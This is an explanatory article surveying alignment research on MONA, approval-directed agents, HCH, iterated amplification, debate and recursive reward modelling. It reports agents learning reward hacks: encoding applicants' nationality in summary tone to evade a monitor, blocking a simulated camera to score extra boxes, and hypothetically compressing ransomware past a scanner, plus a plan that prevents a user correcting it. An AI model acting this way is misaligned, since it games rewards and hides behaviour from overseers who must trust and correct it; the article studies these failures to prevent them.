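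The monitor had little to do with the hiding. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still hid it in the tone instead of stating it. The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before they trained it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that monitoring teaches agents to conceal things, but the comparison between the two training methods is still valid.

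Filan pointed out that a summary might accidentally contain hints of the applicant's nationality, and that even a MONA agent could get more reward by learning to use those hints when it made its decision. Lindner thought this might happen with stronger training, especially since the agent only needed to convey whether the applicant was Welsh or English.

They also discussed why the MONA agent's summaries were useful even though its training never rewarded it for including relevant facts. Lindner attributed this to the applications being short and the summaries having no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly everything. He expected it to do worse with long applications and short summaries unless a rater also checked that the summary contained the important facts.

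### Why feedback on each step was not enough

The loan and programming experiments relate to an older distinction between outcome supervision, which scores only the final result, and process supervision, which scores the steps leading to it. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed process supervision for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), and OpenAI researchers studied it further in 2023.

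Scoring each step was not enough to prevent cheating. The ordinary agents also received a score for each step, but training maximized the sum of the scores, so they learned steps that looked acceptable and led to a high final score.

Lindner told Filan that MONA had begun as a study of process supervision. Some researchers had used the term to mean exactly what MONA does, but it gradually came to mean any feedback on individual steps. In 2025, people who trained reasoning models with process supervision typically still optimized for the sum of the rewards.

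Lindner also described the usual form of RLHF as "kind of MONA already", because it typically optimizes a single response. MONA would matter more for an agent that works for a long time. Developers could let the agent work for an hour and judge whether it was taking a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

### A camera and two boxes

The language model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a simulated four-by-four grid, based on a 2015 example by Armstrong. The grid contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

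The reward is slightly wrong, because the agent earns a point for every box it pushes into the hole. It can block the camera's view with one box, push the other box in without ending the episode, and then push in the first. The agent loses 0.01 points per move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

To simulate an overseer, the team computed a policy that was perfect at the intended task. The approval for a move was the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. Since the policy would push in only one box, blocking the camera brought no extra approval.

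They then computed how agents would behave if they looked ahead anywhere from one move to the full 50. The agent that looked only one move ahead did the task as intended. As agents looked further ahead, more of them blocked the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they discovered the hack.

Random errors in the approval made agents that looked only a few moves ahead less competent. Agents could make up for this by looking somewhat further ahead, and there was still a range of distances at which they did the task without hacking. Lindner told Filan he was surprised by how little the errors mattered. But he regarded random errors as fairly harmless, because they are unlikely to keep favouring the steps that set up a hack. An overseer with a consistent bias towards those steps would be more of a problem.

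The team also trained neural networks with PPO, a common form of policy-gradient training, and averaged ten runs for each method. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it needed to teach the right behaviour from scratch. MONA can also make an agent less likely to discover a hack, but this agent already knew the hack, and changing what training rewarded was enough to make it stop.

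### How approval can let the outcome back in

These experiments required no difficult predictions. In a harder task, designers might be tempted to find out where an action leads instead of asking an overseer to guess. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan task. A model that training did not change read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and approval of the summary depended on whether that decision was correct.

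The hack came back because the agent, which could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, could still learn to influence the frozen model. It wrote warmer summaries for Welsh applicants and colder ones for English applicants, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Using a frozen model resembles decoupled approval in that it removes one way an agent can benefit from its own influence, but the approval still depended on an outcome that the summary could affect.

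An overseer can make approval depend on outcomes to a greater or lesser degree. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, listed here from roughly the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if she finished the task herself | She rejects plans that she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent may mislead her about the action |
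| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack produces it |
| Finishes the task herself and scores the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | It prevents only hacks that the simulator can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and scores the result | It is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

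They expect that the right choice will often be to predict how useful an action will be, since people can judge many plans they could not have devised or carried out. Their main language model experiments used this kind of approval.

An overseer's approval can still depend on outcomes if she predicts them. Filan raised this with Lindner, using Ngo's example of the novel with hidden propaganda. They agreed that the danger arises when the overseer foresees that an action will lead to a high reward but doesn't foresee the bad way in which the agent will get it. Her approval is safe if she foresees both, or if she doesn't foresee the reward and so has no reason to approve the action on that account.

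Lindner could not think of many plausible cases in which a person would be in that position, though he agreed that a prediction market could be. Filan suggested an agent that sets up a company and tells it to make a profit. The overseer can predict that the company will make money but can't follow everything it will do. Lindner answered that an overseer who approved this would in effect be rewarding the outcome in advance. He said that designers have to avoid such approval signals but that the team had no general method for doing so. The example seems important because much of the useful work people might give an agent involves delegating to other people or programs.

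### A reproduction with learned approval

The approval in the camera experiment came from a policy that already contained the right answer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

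| Agent | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| Heath's best agent with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from result files that DeepMind released, so they confirm the original results but are not from a full rerun. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which computes the agent's behaviour exactly instead of training a neural network.

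The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also didn't complete the task in about 88 per cent of episodes. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of the new configurations only once. The learned approval was also crude and may have been too weak a signal to teach the agent much.

The absence of hacking is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to get a second one in. Heath acknowledges that longer training might make the agent competent or might bring the hacking back. Hacking could return because a learned model of approval can have errors that a better-trained agent would exploit.

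### What MONA costs and where it might help

Three months after the MONA paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's wider plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI. It proposes two defences against AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Developers first try to train a system to pursue the intended goals, with AI systems helping people judge its work. In case this fails, they also monitor the system and restrict its access, much as a company would with an untrustworthy employee.

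Other design choices can strengthen both defences but can also make the system less capable. Shah and colleagues give the example of limiting how much a system explores or optimizes during training, which can stop it from discovering reward hacks but also from finding creative solutions. MONA involves the same trade-off, which developers can adjust by changing how many steps ahead they train the agent to look or how much the approval depends on outcomes.

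MONA gives up good strategies that no overseer understands, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Filan proposed measuring this loss by training a Go program on approval from a program about as good as a strong amateur, then seeing how far the trained program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to miss some exceptional moves, but he thought its play could still be well above human level because people can judge moves much better than they can invent them. He had often recognized excellent research proposals from students that he would never have thought of himself.

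DeepMind's experiments provide little evidence about the size of this loss. In each one, ordinary training could exploit an error in the measured reward, so the agent that earned less reward did better work. When the reward is accurate, an agent trained on outcomes may do better.

The experiments were also small and somewhat artificial. Lindner told Filan that nobody would try to build a better programming agent this way, and that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. When the project began, language model agents often failed to explore sensible strategies in more complex tasks, so training had little to improve on. By 2025, he thought such experiments would be much easier.

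Farquhar and colleagues also tried a richer setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as signaling with their opening bids how much they were willing to pay. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

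MONA's benefits depend on whether there are hacks that developers can't detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner might catch the software, but if developers then trained the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, the agent could learn to compress the software to evade it. They compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the software unless its overseer considered this useful.

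In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems, because developers could usually detect reward hacking and fix the reward before the hacking caused serious harm. As systems became more capable, they expected, developers would have to assume that some important kinds of reward hacking would escape detection or be impossible to fix. They wrote that MONA might then be necessary but would not be enough by itself.

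MONA does not protect against hacks that fit inside a single step, such as flattering the user in one reply, so anyone using it has to decide what counts as a step. If steps are too short, the overseer has to provide many more ratings, which are already likely to cost more than MONA saves in computation. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. He expected AI assistance to help overseers rate longer steps accurately.

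## How approval-direction grew into amplification

Lindner's hope that AI systems will help people judge other AI systems is almost as old as approval-direction. An approval-directed agent works best with a very capable overseer, and in December 2014 Christiano proposed creating one by having the agent help rate its own actions. Over the next four years this idea grew into amplification, which makes an overseer more capable by letting them consult copies of a trained assistant.

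### Letting Arthur help Hugh

A weak overseer who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly more capable than himself. That agent, given enough time, can judge one slightly more capable still. Christiano called this bootstrapping and expected it to continue until the limit was the available technology rather than the overseer's ability.

He defined Hugh's rating of an action as the rating Hugh would give if Arthur asked for one instead of taking the action. Hugh can consult Arthur before replying. Suppose Arthur proposes that Hugh sign a lease on an office. Hugh knows little about property, so he asks one copy of Arthur how the rent compares with that of similar offices nearby, and another which clauses would let the landlord raise it. Those copies are also approval-directed, so they give the answers they expect Hugh to rate highest, and he could consult more copies to help him rate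 those answers. The definition includes this endless chain of consultations even before Arthur has acted.

Nobody has to run the whole chain, because Arthur can learn from examples. The system asks Hugh to rate some of Arthur's proposed actions, chosen at random, and his answers train a model of his judgment. At first Arthur is little help, so the ratings are about as good as Hugh could give alone. As Arthur improves, it helps Hugh give better ratings, which become Arthur's new training data. The 2015 protocol used the same idea when it let the operator start further agents to examine a proposal.

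With this help, the overseer only has to remain slightly smarter than the agent he is rating. But if a copy of Arthur knows that the landlord is about to go bankrupt and doesn't mention it, asking the copy doesn't improve Hugh's rating. Bootstrapping therefore still needs a solution to informed oversight.

### A tree of people

In January 2016, Christiano named an idealized version of the scheme HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Yudkowsky had suggested using a recursive acronym. In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

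Suppose each person in this tree asks 10 sub-questions, and the tree stops four levels below the first Hugh. The levels contain 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. The people at the lowest level answer 10,000 questions in total, but nobody in the tree has to handle more than 10 answers. If all 11,111 people spend an hour each, together they do more than five years of full-time work to answer a single question.

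HCH replaces the single long reflection of the 2012 scheme with many short ones. When Christiano named it, he thought it was the best precise way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", although he said it had plenty of problems.

HCH itself requires perfect imitation of a person, so Christiano described versions that engineers could build:

- A prediction algorithm predicts what Hugh would say after consulting the same algorithm.
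- A reinforcement learner gives the answer that Hugh would rate highest after consulting the same learner.
- A prediction market estimates what Hugh would say after consulting the same market.

The prediction algorithm in this list only predicts what Hugh would say with the algorithm's own answers in front of him, not what the ideal tree would say. Christiano expected this to give worse predictions in general, but to be easier to implement.

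None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it, and he did not know whether they would be as capable. His intuition was that the system built on a reinforcement learner could probably match the learner's ability, and that the other two probably could not match the predictor or the market. He also saw a conflict between usefulness and safety. If Hugh ignores any answer he finds suspicious, the system becomes less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

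### From small steps to ALBA

A tree of Hughs is useful only if Hugh can divide a hard question into easier ones. In February 2016, Christiano turned to breaking a large problem into small steps that an overseer could approve one by one. For instance, Hugh may be unable to judge a 500-page budget, but he can approve a proposal to split it by department, and then one to compare a single department's travel costs with last year's.

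ALBA is a training scheme based on these ideas. Christiano (2017) presented it that January as a way of bootstrapping reward functions for reinforcement learning. Engineers already had algorithms that could maximize a reward, and the main difficulty was producing a reward worth maximizing. In ALBA, an overseer supplies the reward with help from agents the scheme has already trained.

He wanted to find an aligned counterpart for whatever kind of AI turned out to work, and he noted that each kind posed a different problem. If the counterpart performed as well as the original, nobody would have a reason to use the unaligned version. If it performed worse, developers would be tempted to skimp on alignment, and society would face a legal and political problem that grew harder as the gap widened.

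*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critique by a sympathetic researcher, identifies three parts of ALBA:

- **Capability amplification** combines a person and existing agents into a more capable overseer.
- **Informed oversight** gives that overseer access to what the new agent knows.
- **Red teams** look for situations in which the new agent would fail badly.

According to the critique, ALBA can only match systems whose ability comes from learning. People can give a system feedback on whether it recognized an object, but they have no comparable feedback for philosophy. An AI might instead get its abilities from closely resembling the human brain, from evolving in one large simulated world, or from following explicit rules of reasoning, and ALBA would offer no aligned counterpart. The critique also describes each part of the scheme as plausible but hard to research,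 because there is no formal model of a limited reasoner under which HCH would work, and no proof that people fit such a model.

Christiano replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI, posed harder safety problems than the alternatives, and was easier to study. For capability amplification, he hoped for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each one. He did not expect a formal proof. The success of large language models since then supports his choice to start with learning, though today's systems also get some of their ability from searching and reasoning at length before they answer.

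In the same exchange, a commenter doubted that anyone could show that such a scheme would reach the conclusions a group of people would reach in ideal conditions. Christiano answered that it did not have to, because the AI only had to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflected however they preferred. This requirement is weaker than the one he had set with HCH, which was supposed to specify what a person would conclude.

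Another critic questioned whether "aligned" means anything unless a level of capability is specified. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in every situation people have thought of, yet give meaningless values in situations that only a more powerful agent could create. Christiano thought the phrase "aligned at capacity c" had a superficially plausible meaning, but he agreed that this was a likely place for his whole approach to fail. In his work on capability amplification, he had asked whether people could define good behaviour for agents more capable than any that amplification could produce.

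### The loop

The later version, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), reduces the scheme to two operations. Amplification produces a slow, capable overseer from a person and several copies of a model. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce, or win the approval of, that overseer. With a human H and a model A, the loop is:

1. Start with H and an untrained A.
2. Let H work on tasks with the help of several copies of A.
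3. Train a new A on the results, by imitation or by approval.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new A.

In symbols, each round replaces A with Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

The loop rebuilds the tree of people from the bottom up. If H may consult 10 copies and the original A is useless, the model from the first round at best matches one person working alone. The second model matches a person with 10 such helpers, or 11 people in all. The third matches 111 people, the fourth 1,111 and the fifth 11,111, which is the whole tree from the earlier example. In each round H asks only 10 questions per task, and after training the model can answer without consulting anyone. These figures assume every round of distillation is perfect.

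AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search algorithm used the network many times to find better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those better moves immediately. The search was the amplification and the training was the distillation. But AlphaGo Zero's search algorithm was fixed, and the rules of Go determined who had won. In IDA, a person decides what to ask and how to use the answers, and there is no external score.

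Suppose H is training a personal assistant. The first useful model can do roughly what H would do, but much faster, and H can run as many copies as H wants. H can have one copy find a time for a weekly meeting, another order lunch for a client, and another balance the client's budget. H then combines their work into something better than H could have produced alone in the same time, and the next model learns to produce that result directly.

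The copies don't have to work together efficiently. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the next model can still learn from them. If training lost none of the gain, eight such rounds would more than double the original performance. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no careers or rivalries to manage.

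"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An AI trained to imitate human judgments might only reproduce bad ones, and waiting to see how each system performs could take ten years. With amplification, a human expert, H, asks copies of the model to compare usefulness, compare costs and search for risks. The copy comparing costs might ask others about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. H then decides how much risk to accept and how to weigh present costs against later ones. The model is supposed to learn these value judgments along with the facts.

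The loop can produce a safe and very capable agent only if both operations preserve alignment and at least some people are good enough at delegating to keep becoming more capable as they get more help. The finished agent should need about as much compute to run as any other trained model, but it was unclear how much compute the training would take.

*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* treats approval-directed agents and IDA as two separate foundations of Christiano's work. The first is the belief that such agents are possible, and the second is a proposed way to build them.

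### Training by imitation or by approval

Step 3 of the loop leaves open how the new model learns. The choice is the one Christiano faced in the original family of designs, except that Hugh now has helpers:

| | Imitative amplification | Approval-based amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What Hugh and the copies produce | An answer | A rating of the new model's answer |
| What the new model learns to do | Give the same answer | Earn a high rating |
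| What it keeps from the original design | It aims to do nothing its overseer wouldn't do | It can find answers its overseer could only recognize |
| What can go wrong | It can't match the overseer and approximates badly | It finds answers that fool the overseer |

For example, Hugh and ten copies of Arthur might need to draw up a school timetable. In imitative amplification, the group draws one up and the new Arthur learns to produce the same kind of timetable, including any awkward gaps the group failed to remove. In approval-based amplification, the new Arthur proposes a timetable, one copy checks for clashes, another checks how far pupils have to walk between lessons, and Hugh gives a rating. The new Arthur might find a much better timetable than the group could have made, but it might also get a high rating for one that leaves teachers without a lunch break, because nobody checks for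 that.

One reader of an outline of IDA thought the imitative version was safe because the model would in effect be copying a large group of people. He thought the version with ratings was unsafe, and asked for separate names so that people would stop confusing the two.

Another reader noticed a danger in adding up ratings over time. If Arthur gets a high rating for each reasonable action, it might create situations that call for especially reasonable ones, such as letting a deadline slip so that Hugh can watch it rescue the project. One reply suggested rewarding the change in how good Hugh considers the situation. If V(s) is his evaluation of state s, the reward for moving from s₀ to s₁ is

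V(s₁) − V(s₀)

If the project goes from 5 to 2 and back up to 9, Arthur receives −3 and then +7. The total is 4, the same as for going straight from 5 to 9, so Arthur gains nothing from the crisis. But as the same reader pointed out, the rewards always add up to the final value minus the starting value, so an agent that maximizes the total is again pursuing outcomes. The defence was that this is acceptable over short periods, when the aim is only to get roughly human-level behaviour from human-level oversight. MONA instead avoids the staged rescue by not letting the later rating reinforce the earlier mistake.

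### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the imitative version at OpenAI. They used a short program in place of the human expert because a real person would have complicated the first test. They chose five mathematical puzzles with known solutions, which, in OpenAI's words, "we pretend we don't know". The program could split each puzzle into easier ones but could not solve it efficiently that way.

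In one puzzle, the model sees a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. If σ(x) is the position of item x after one shuffle, the program splits a question about 13 shuffles like this:

σ¹³(x) = σ( σ⁶( σ⁶(x) ) )

To find where x goes after 13 shuffles, the program queries the model for x's position after six, then for where the item in that position goes after another six. It looks up the last shuffle directly. Single lookups are always correct, and they are the program's only source of facts about the puzzle. Splitting the problem this way until only single lookups remained would be no faster than performing the shuffles one at a time.

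Since the method was meant for human experts, whose time is expensive, the team also trained a second model to imitate the program's part. Four processes ran side by side:

1. The program answered some questions with the main model's help, and the system recorded its decisions.
2. The second model learned to predict which sub-questions the program would ask and how it would combine the answers.
3. The second model took over the program's part and answered many more questions with the main model's help.
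4. The main model learned to give those answers directly.

At first the main model gave random answers, so its help was useless. But the program could answer questions about two or three shuffles with lookups alone, and the model learned to answer those. The model could then help the program with four to seven shuffles, and so on up to 63. Once trained, the model could use a shortcut instead of following the program's steps.

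The number of times the team had to call on the program was small:

| Puzzle | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Asks about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Variables defined by earlier variables | Finds the values of the two variables in the definition | 6,000 |
| Label of a connected group of points | Finds a point nearer the label and asks about that | 20,000 |
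| Shortest path in a network | Finds the first step, then the distance that remains | 24,000 |
| Sum over a pattern with blanks | Fills the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly, taking somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed only the thousands of calls in the table, because splitting a puzzle is much simpler to learn than solving it. Both methods started with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones.

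A model can therefore learn to solve problems from a teacher that knows only how to divide them, and training can remain stable even though the teacher keeps changing. This was not obvious beforehand, because a model that learns partly from its own answers might have made no progress. But these puzzles divide exactly, and a program can check whether two sub-answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiment gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do.

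The designers have to train the model on the sub-questions as well as the questions they care about. In the experiment, they could choose a set of puzzles that already included both, but for a real task they would have to work out which sub-questions people might ask. The experiment did not test approval, although Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would use the amplified overseer to learn a reward and then train the model to maximize it.

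### Debate and recursive reward modelling

In 2018, researchers proposed two other ways to strengthen a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with one of them, debate, while trying to understand amplification better, and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one said the most useful true things. If one recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali, the first can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can reply that an express service takes two weeks. Because the debate follows only the point in dispute, it would take a single branch through the tree of 11,111 questions, and the judge would look at five. This works if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and think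 should be tested by experiment.

In a version without language, the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 per cent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing pixels to reveal, the honest player won 88.9 per cent of the time. If the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time.

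The original theory assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI for an exponential number of steps, and did not deal well with AI systems that behave partly at random. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules under which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Work on the method continues with *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which came out of a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

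Recursive reward modelling, which DeepMind researchers proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, uses assistants that specialize in evaluation to help a person judge an agent's work. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user first trains simpler agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user rates the novels with their help. A reward model learns from these ratings and is then used to train the novel-writing agent. That agent, or a similar one, can later help the user evaluate work on a harder task. The paper describes this method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation.

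The user has to divide the evaluation so that every aspect is covered, because a new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no assistant checks whether the novel copies another book, the novelist has no reason to avoid copying. The DeepMind proposal suggests training one agent to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the first has missed.

In recursive reward modelling, the user also rates outcomes and leaves the agent to work out which actions produce good ones, whereas in approval-direction Hugh rates an action before anyone sees where it leads. A user who rates outcomes relies more on the assistants to notice those that only look good.

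## Whether amplified human judgment stays reliable

Amplification copies and combines a person's judgment over many rounds before it reaches the most capable agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that the human's role becomes "kind of minimal" by the end of training, when a few copies of the current AI together oversee it. By then the person has little chance to correct a mistake they made at the start. Whether the mistake persists depends largely on whether the copies make it independently of one another.

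Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a judge gets each one wrong 1 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Now let three judges vote on every step. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them slip together, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Over 100 steps, this leaves about a 3 per cent chance of an error. But if all three have the same blind spot, they go wrong on the same steps and the vote changes nothing. Even a small overlap does a lot of damage:

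| Who judges each step | Chance of at least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One judge | 63% |
| Three judges with independent errors | 3% |
| Three judges who share one error in ten | 12% |
| Three judges who share every error | 63% |

If the judges share one error in ten, even a thousand of them would leave a nearly 10 per cent chance of error, because voting removes only independent errors.

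### Outvoting occasional failures

Christiano named the two halves of this problem in October 2016. Reliability amplification combines several agents that occasionally fail into a group that fails less often. Security amplification combines agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

Christiano needed reliability amplification because adding helpers makes occasional failures more frequent. If each copy of Arthur goes badly wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one bad copy is enough to ruin the result, a group of ten fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. After a few more rounds of amplification, failure is almost certain.

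His remedy was a vote among three copies. They discuss the decision, each proposes an action, and each approves as many of the three proposals as it likes. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each copy is bad about 1 per cent of the time, two will be bad at once only about three times in 10,000, but a single bad copy will occur about three times in 100. If the two good copies then can't recognize a good proposal, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, and the group fails about 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy would. The vote helps only if good copies can recognize each other's good proposals better than chance.

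This is harder than checking a sum, which has one right answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies with different good answers can't agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. For a plan with many steps, the copies must also build a shared understanding of it, so that the others can carry on if the one that devised it fails. And the copies must be about equally capable, since two people arguing with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose.

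Voting also uses up time that the copies could have spent on the task. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of reliability amplification costs Δ in ability and divides the failure rate by R. The system can become both more capable and more reliable if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, suppose each round of the first kind adds 3 points of ability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while each round of the second kind removes 4 points and divides the failure rate by 100. Two rounds of the first kind and one of the second add 2 points overall and leave the failure rate unchanged. Christiano thought real systems might well meet this condition but called it "definitely not a sure thing".

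An agent trained on approval gets some of this protection without a vote. Suppose Hugh means to rate a disastrous action 0 but enters a 1 by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The action's average rating is 0.01, so Arthur still avoids it. If Arthur instead imitated Hugh's decisions, it would repeat his mistakes about as often as he makes them. Averaging fails if a particular disastrous action fools Hugh every time, because its average rating is then 1.

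### Attacks that fool every copy

An argument that persuades one copy of Hugh to sabotage the group will also persuade the other copies. Christiano calls such a message an attack in *Universality and security amplification*, and proposes that no copy see all of it. The group breaks a complicated question into simpler ones until it reaches questions too simple to contain an attack. If this works, the simplest attack on the group is more complicated than the simplest attack on a person, and a group made of such groups is even harder to attack.

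The argument needs five things to be true:

- There is a procedure for breaking questions down.
- There is a suitable measure of how complex a question is.
- Every question above some basic level breaks into strictly simpler ones.
- Every question at or below that level is safe.
- A group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagined asking a well-meaning person to make up questions at random. A question that comes up with probability µ has a complexity of −log₂ µ, so one with a 1 in 1,024 chance has a complexity of 10 bits. A piece such as "when did this happen?" is simple because it could come from many larger questions, about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or almost anything else. If each question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than the original question as long as someone who saw only the piece would put the chance that it came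 from that question below 1 in 32. Each piece therefore has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and hoped for a better one.

He thought people could test the safety of simple questions by brute force. Someone who generates a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce 2 million. Searching deliberately for dangerous questions might turn up attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as chance would, so the ten could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack against a careful, well-briefed person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. On his scale, this puts the danger point somewhere between about 27 and 100 bits.

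One of his examples is an agent that fails whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire". In a group of copies of this agent, one might see only "playing", while another is told only that a sentence contains a negation. To trigger the failure, an attacker would have to make some copy reassemble the phrase, even though the copies can vary their wording at random.

A wrong but convincing argument is harder to break up. Hugh could evaluate it in pieces and then ask other copies of himself whether his evaluation was sound. But an attacker might find an argument that convinces Hugh, and whose evaluation also convinces the copies who review it, and so on at every level. No number of reviews would then remove the weakness. Christiano could not construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that accepting an argument that passed every review would be a mistake.

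He later added that meta-execution, the particular procedure he had proposed, clearly could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even a successful version would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and training can introduce others.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

The last of the five conditions was also the main target of a long critique Yudkowsky wrote in 2018. He imagined training good people to operate the parts of a simple computer, each following rules for reading and writing symbols. If the computer ran a harmful program, their goodness would make no difference, because none of them would know what the program was doing.

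Yudkowsky thought amplification might produce something similar. He asked how a system of copies that each know arithmetic, work for one day, and could learn algebra by the evening could invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical method for training neural networks that no everyday metaphor explains. He suspected they could do it only by blindly running a larger process that understood things they did not. Their good intentions could not guide that process, and if it worked to win their approval, it might manipulate them.

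Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system becomes misaligned because of specific optimization pressures inside it, so he wanted to start with weak agents free of harmful optimization, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide intellectual work, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two men predicted different results.

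*Universality and security amplification* gives an example of how harmful optimization might enter the system unnoticed. A copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions seem harmless, but the answer to the second may be a plan to pursue the described values regardless of what the user says next. If the description is slightly wrong, the plan may include stopping the user from correcting the error. Christiano concluded that the people in the system would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause trouble, because being sensible would not be enough.

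In a later discussion, he suggested asking "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", which allows the answer "check with the user". The two questions are similar enough that a tired or hurried person could easily ask the wrong one, and every copy of that person might do the same.

Yudkowsky also questioned the copying. He thought exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid many dangers, because the imitator would have only the person's properties. An imitator that was a little less clever would probably be all right too. But one that only had to look right to a human inspector could hide anything the inspector couldn't detect. His example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Christiano accepted that exact imitation was unrealistic. He relied on informed oversight and on training systems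 to behave well even in the worst case, and said if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

Yudkowsky also questioned how far amplification could go. He compared it to a Go network that runs for longer and longer and learns from its own conclusions, with no record of who won. The network will settle on a move, but nothing outside it shows whether that move is the best one. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think indefinitely, though he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. Given that limit, amplification may keep any error that a person would never notice, even with unlimited time.

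### What Hugh cannot pass on in pieces

Some human abilities cannot be split into smaller tasks. A translator who has read thousands of French sentences may choose the right English phrase without being able to explain why. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the group loses that skill and may end up recommending a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, which in effect leaves an "impoverished" overseer that can answer only the billion or so most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of such an overseer could still become arbitrarily capable by learning from sources in the outside world.

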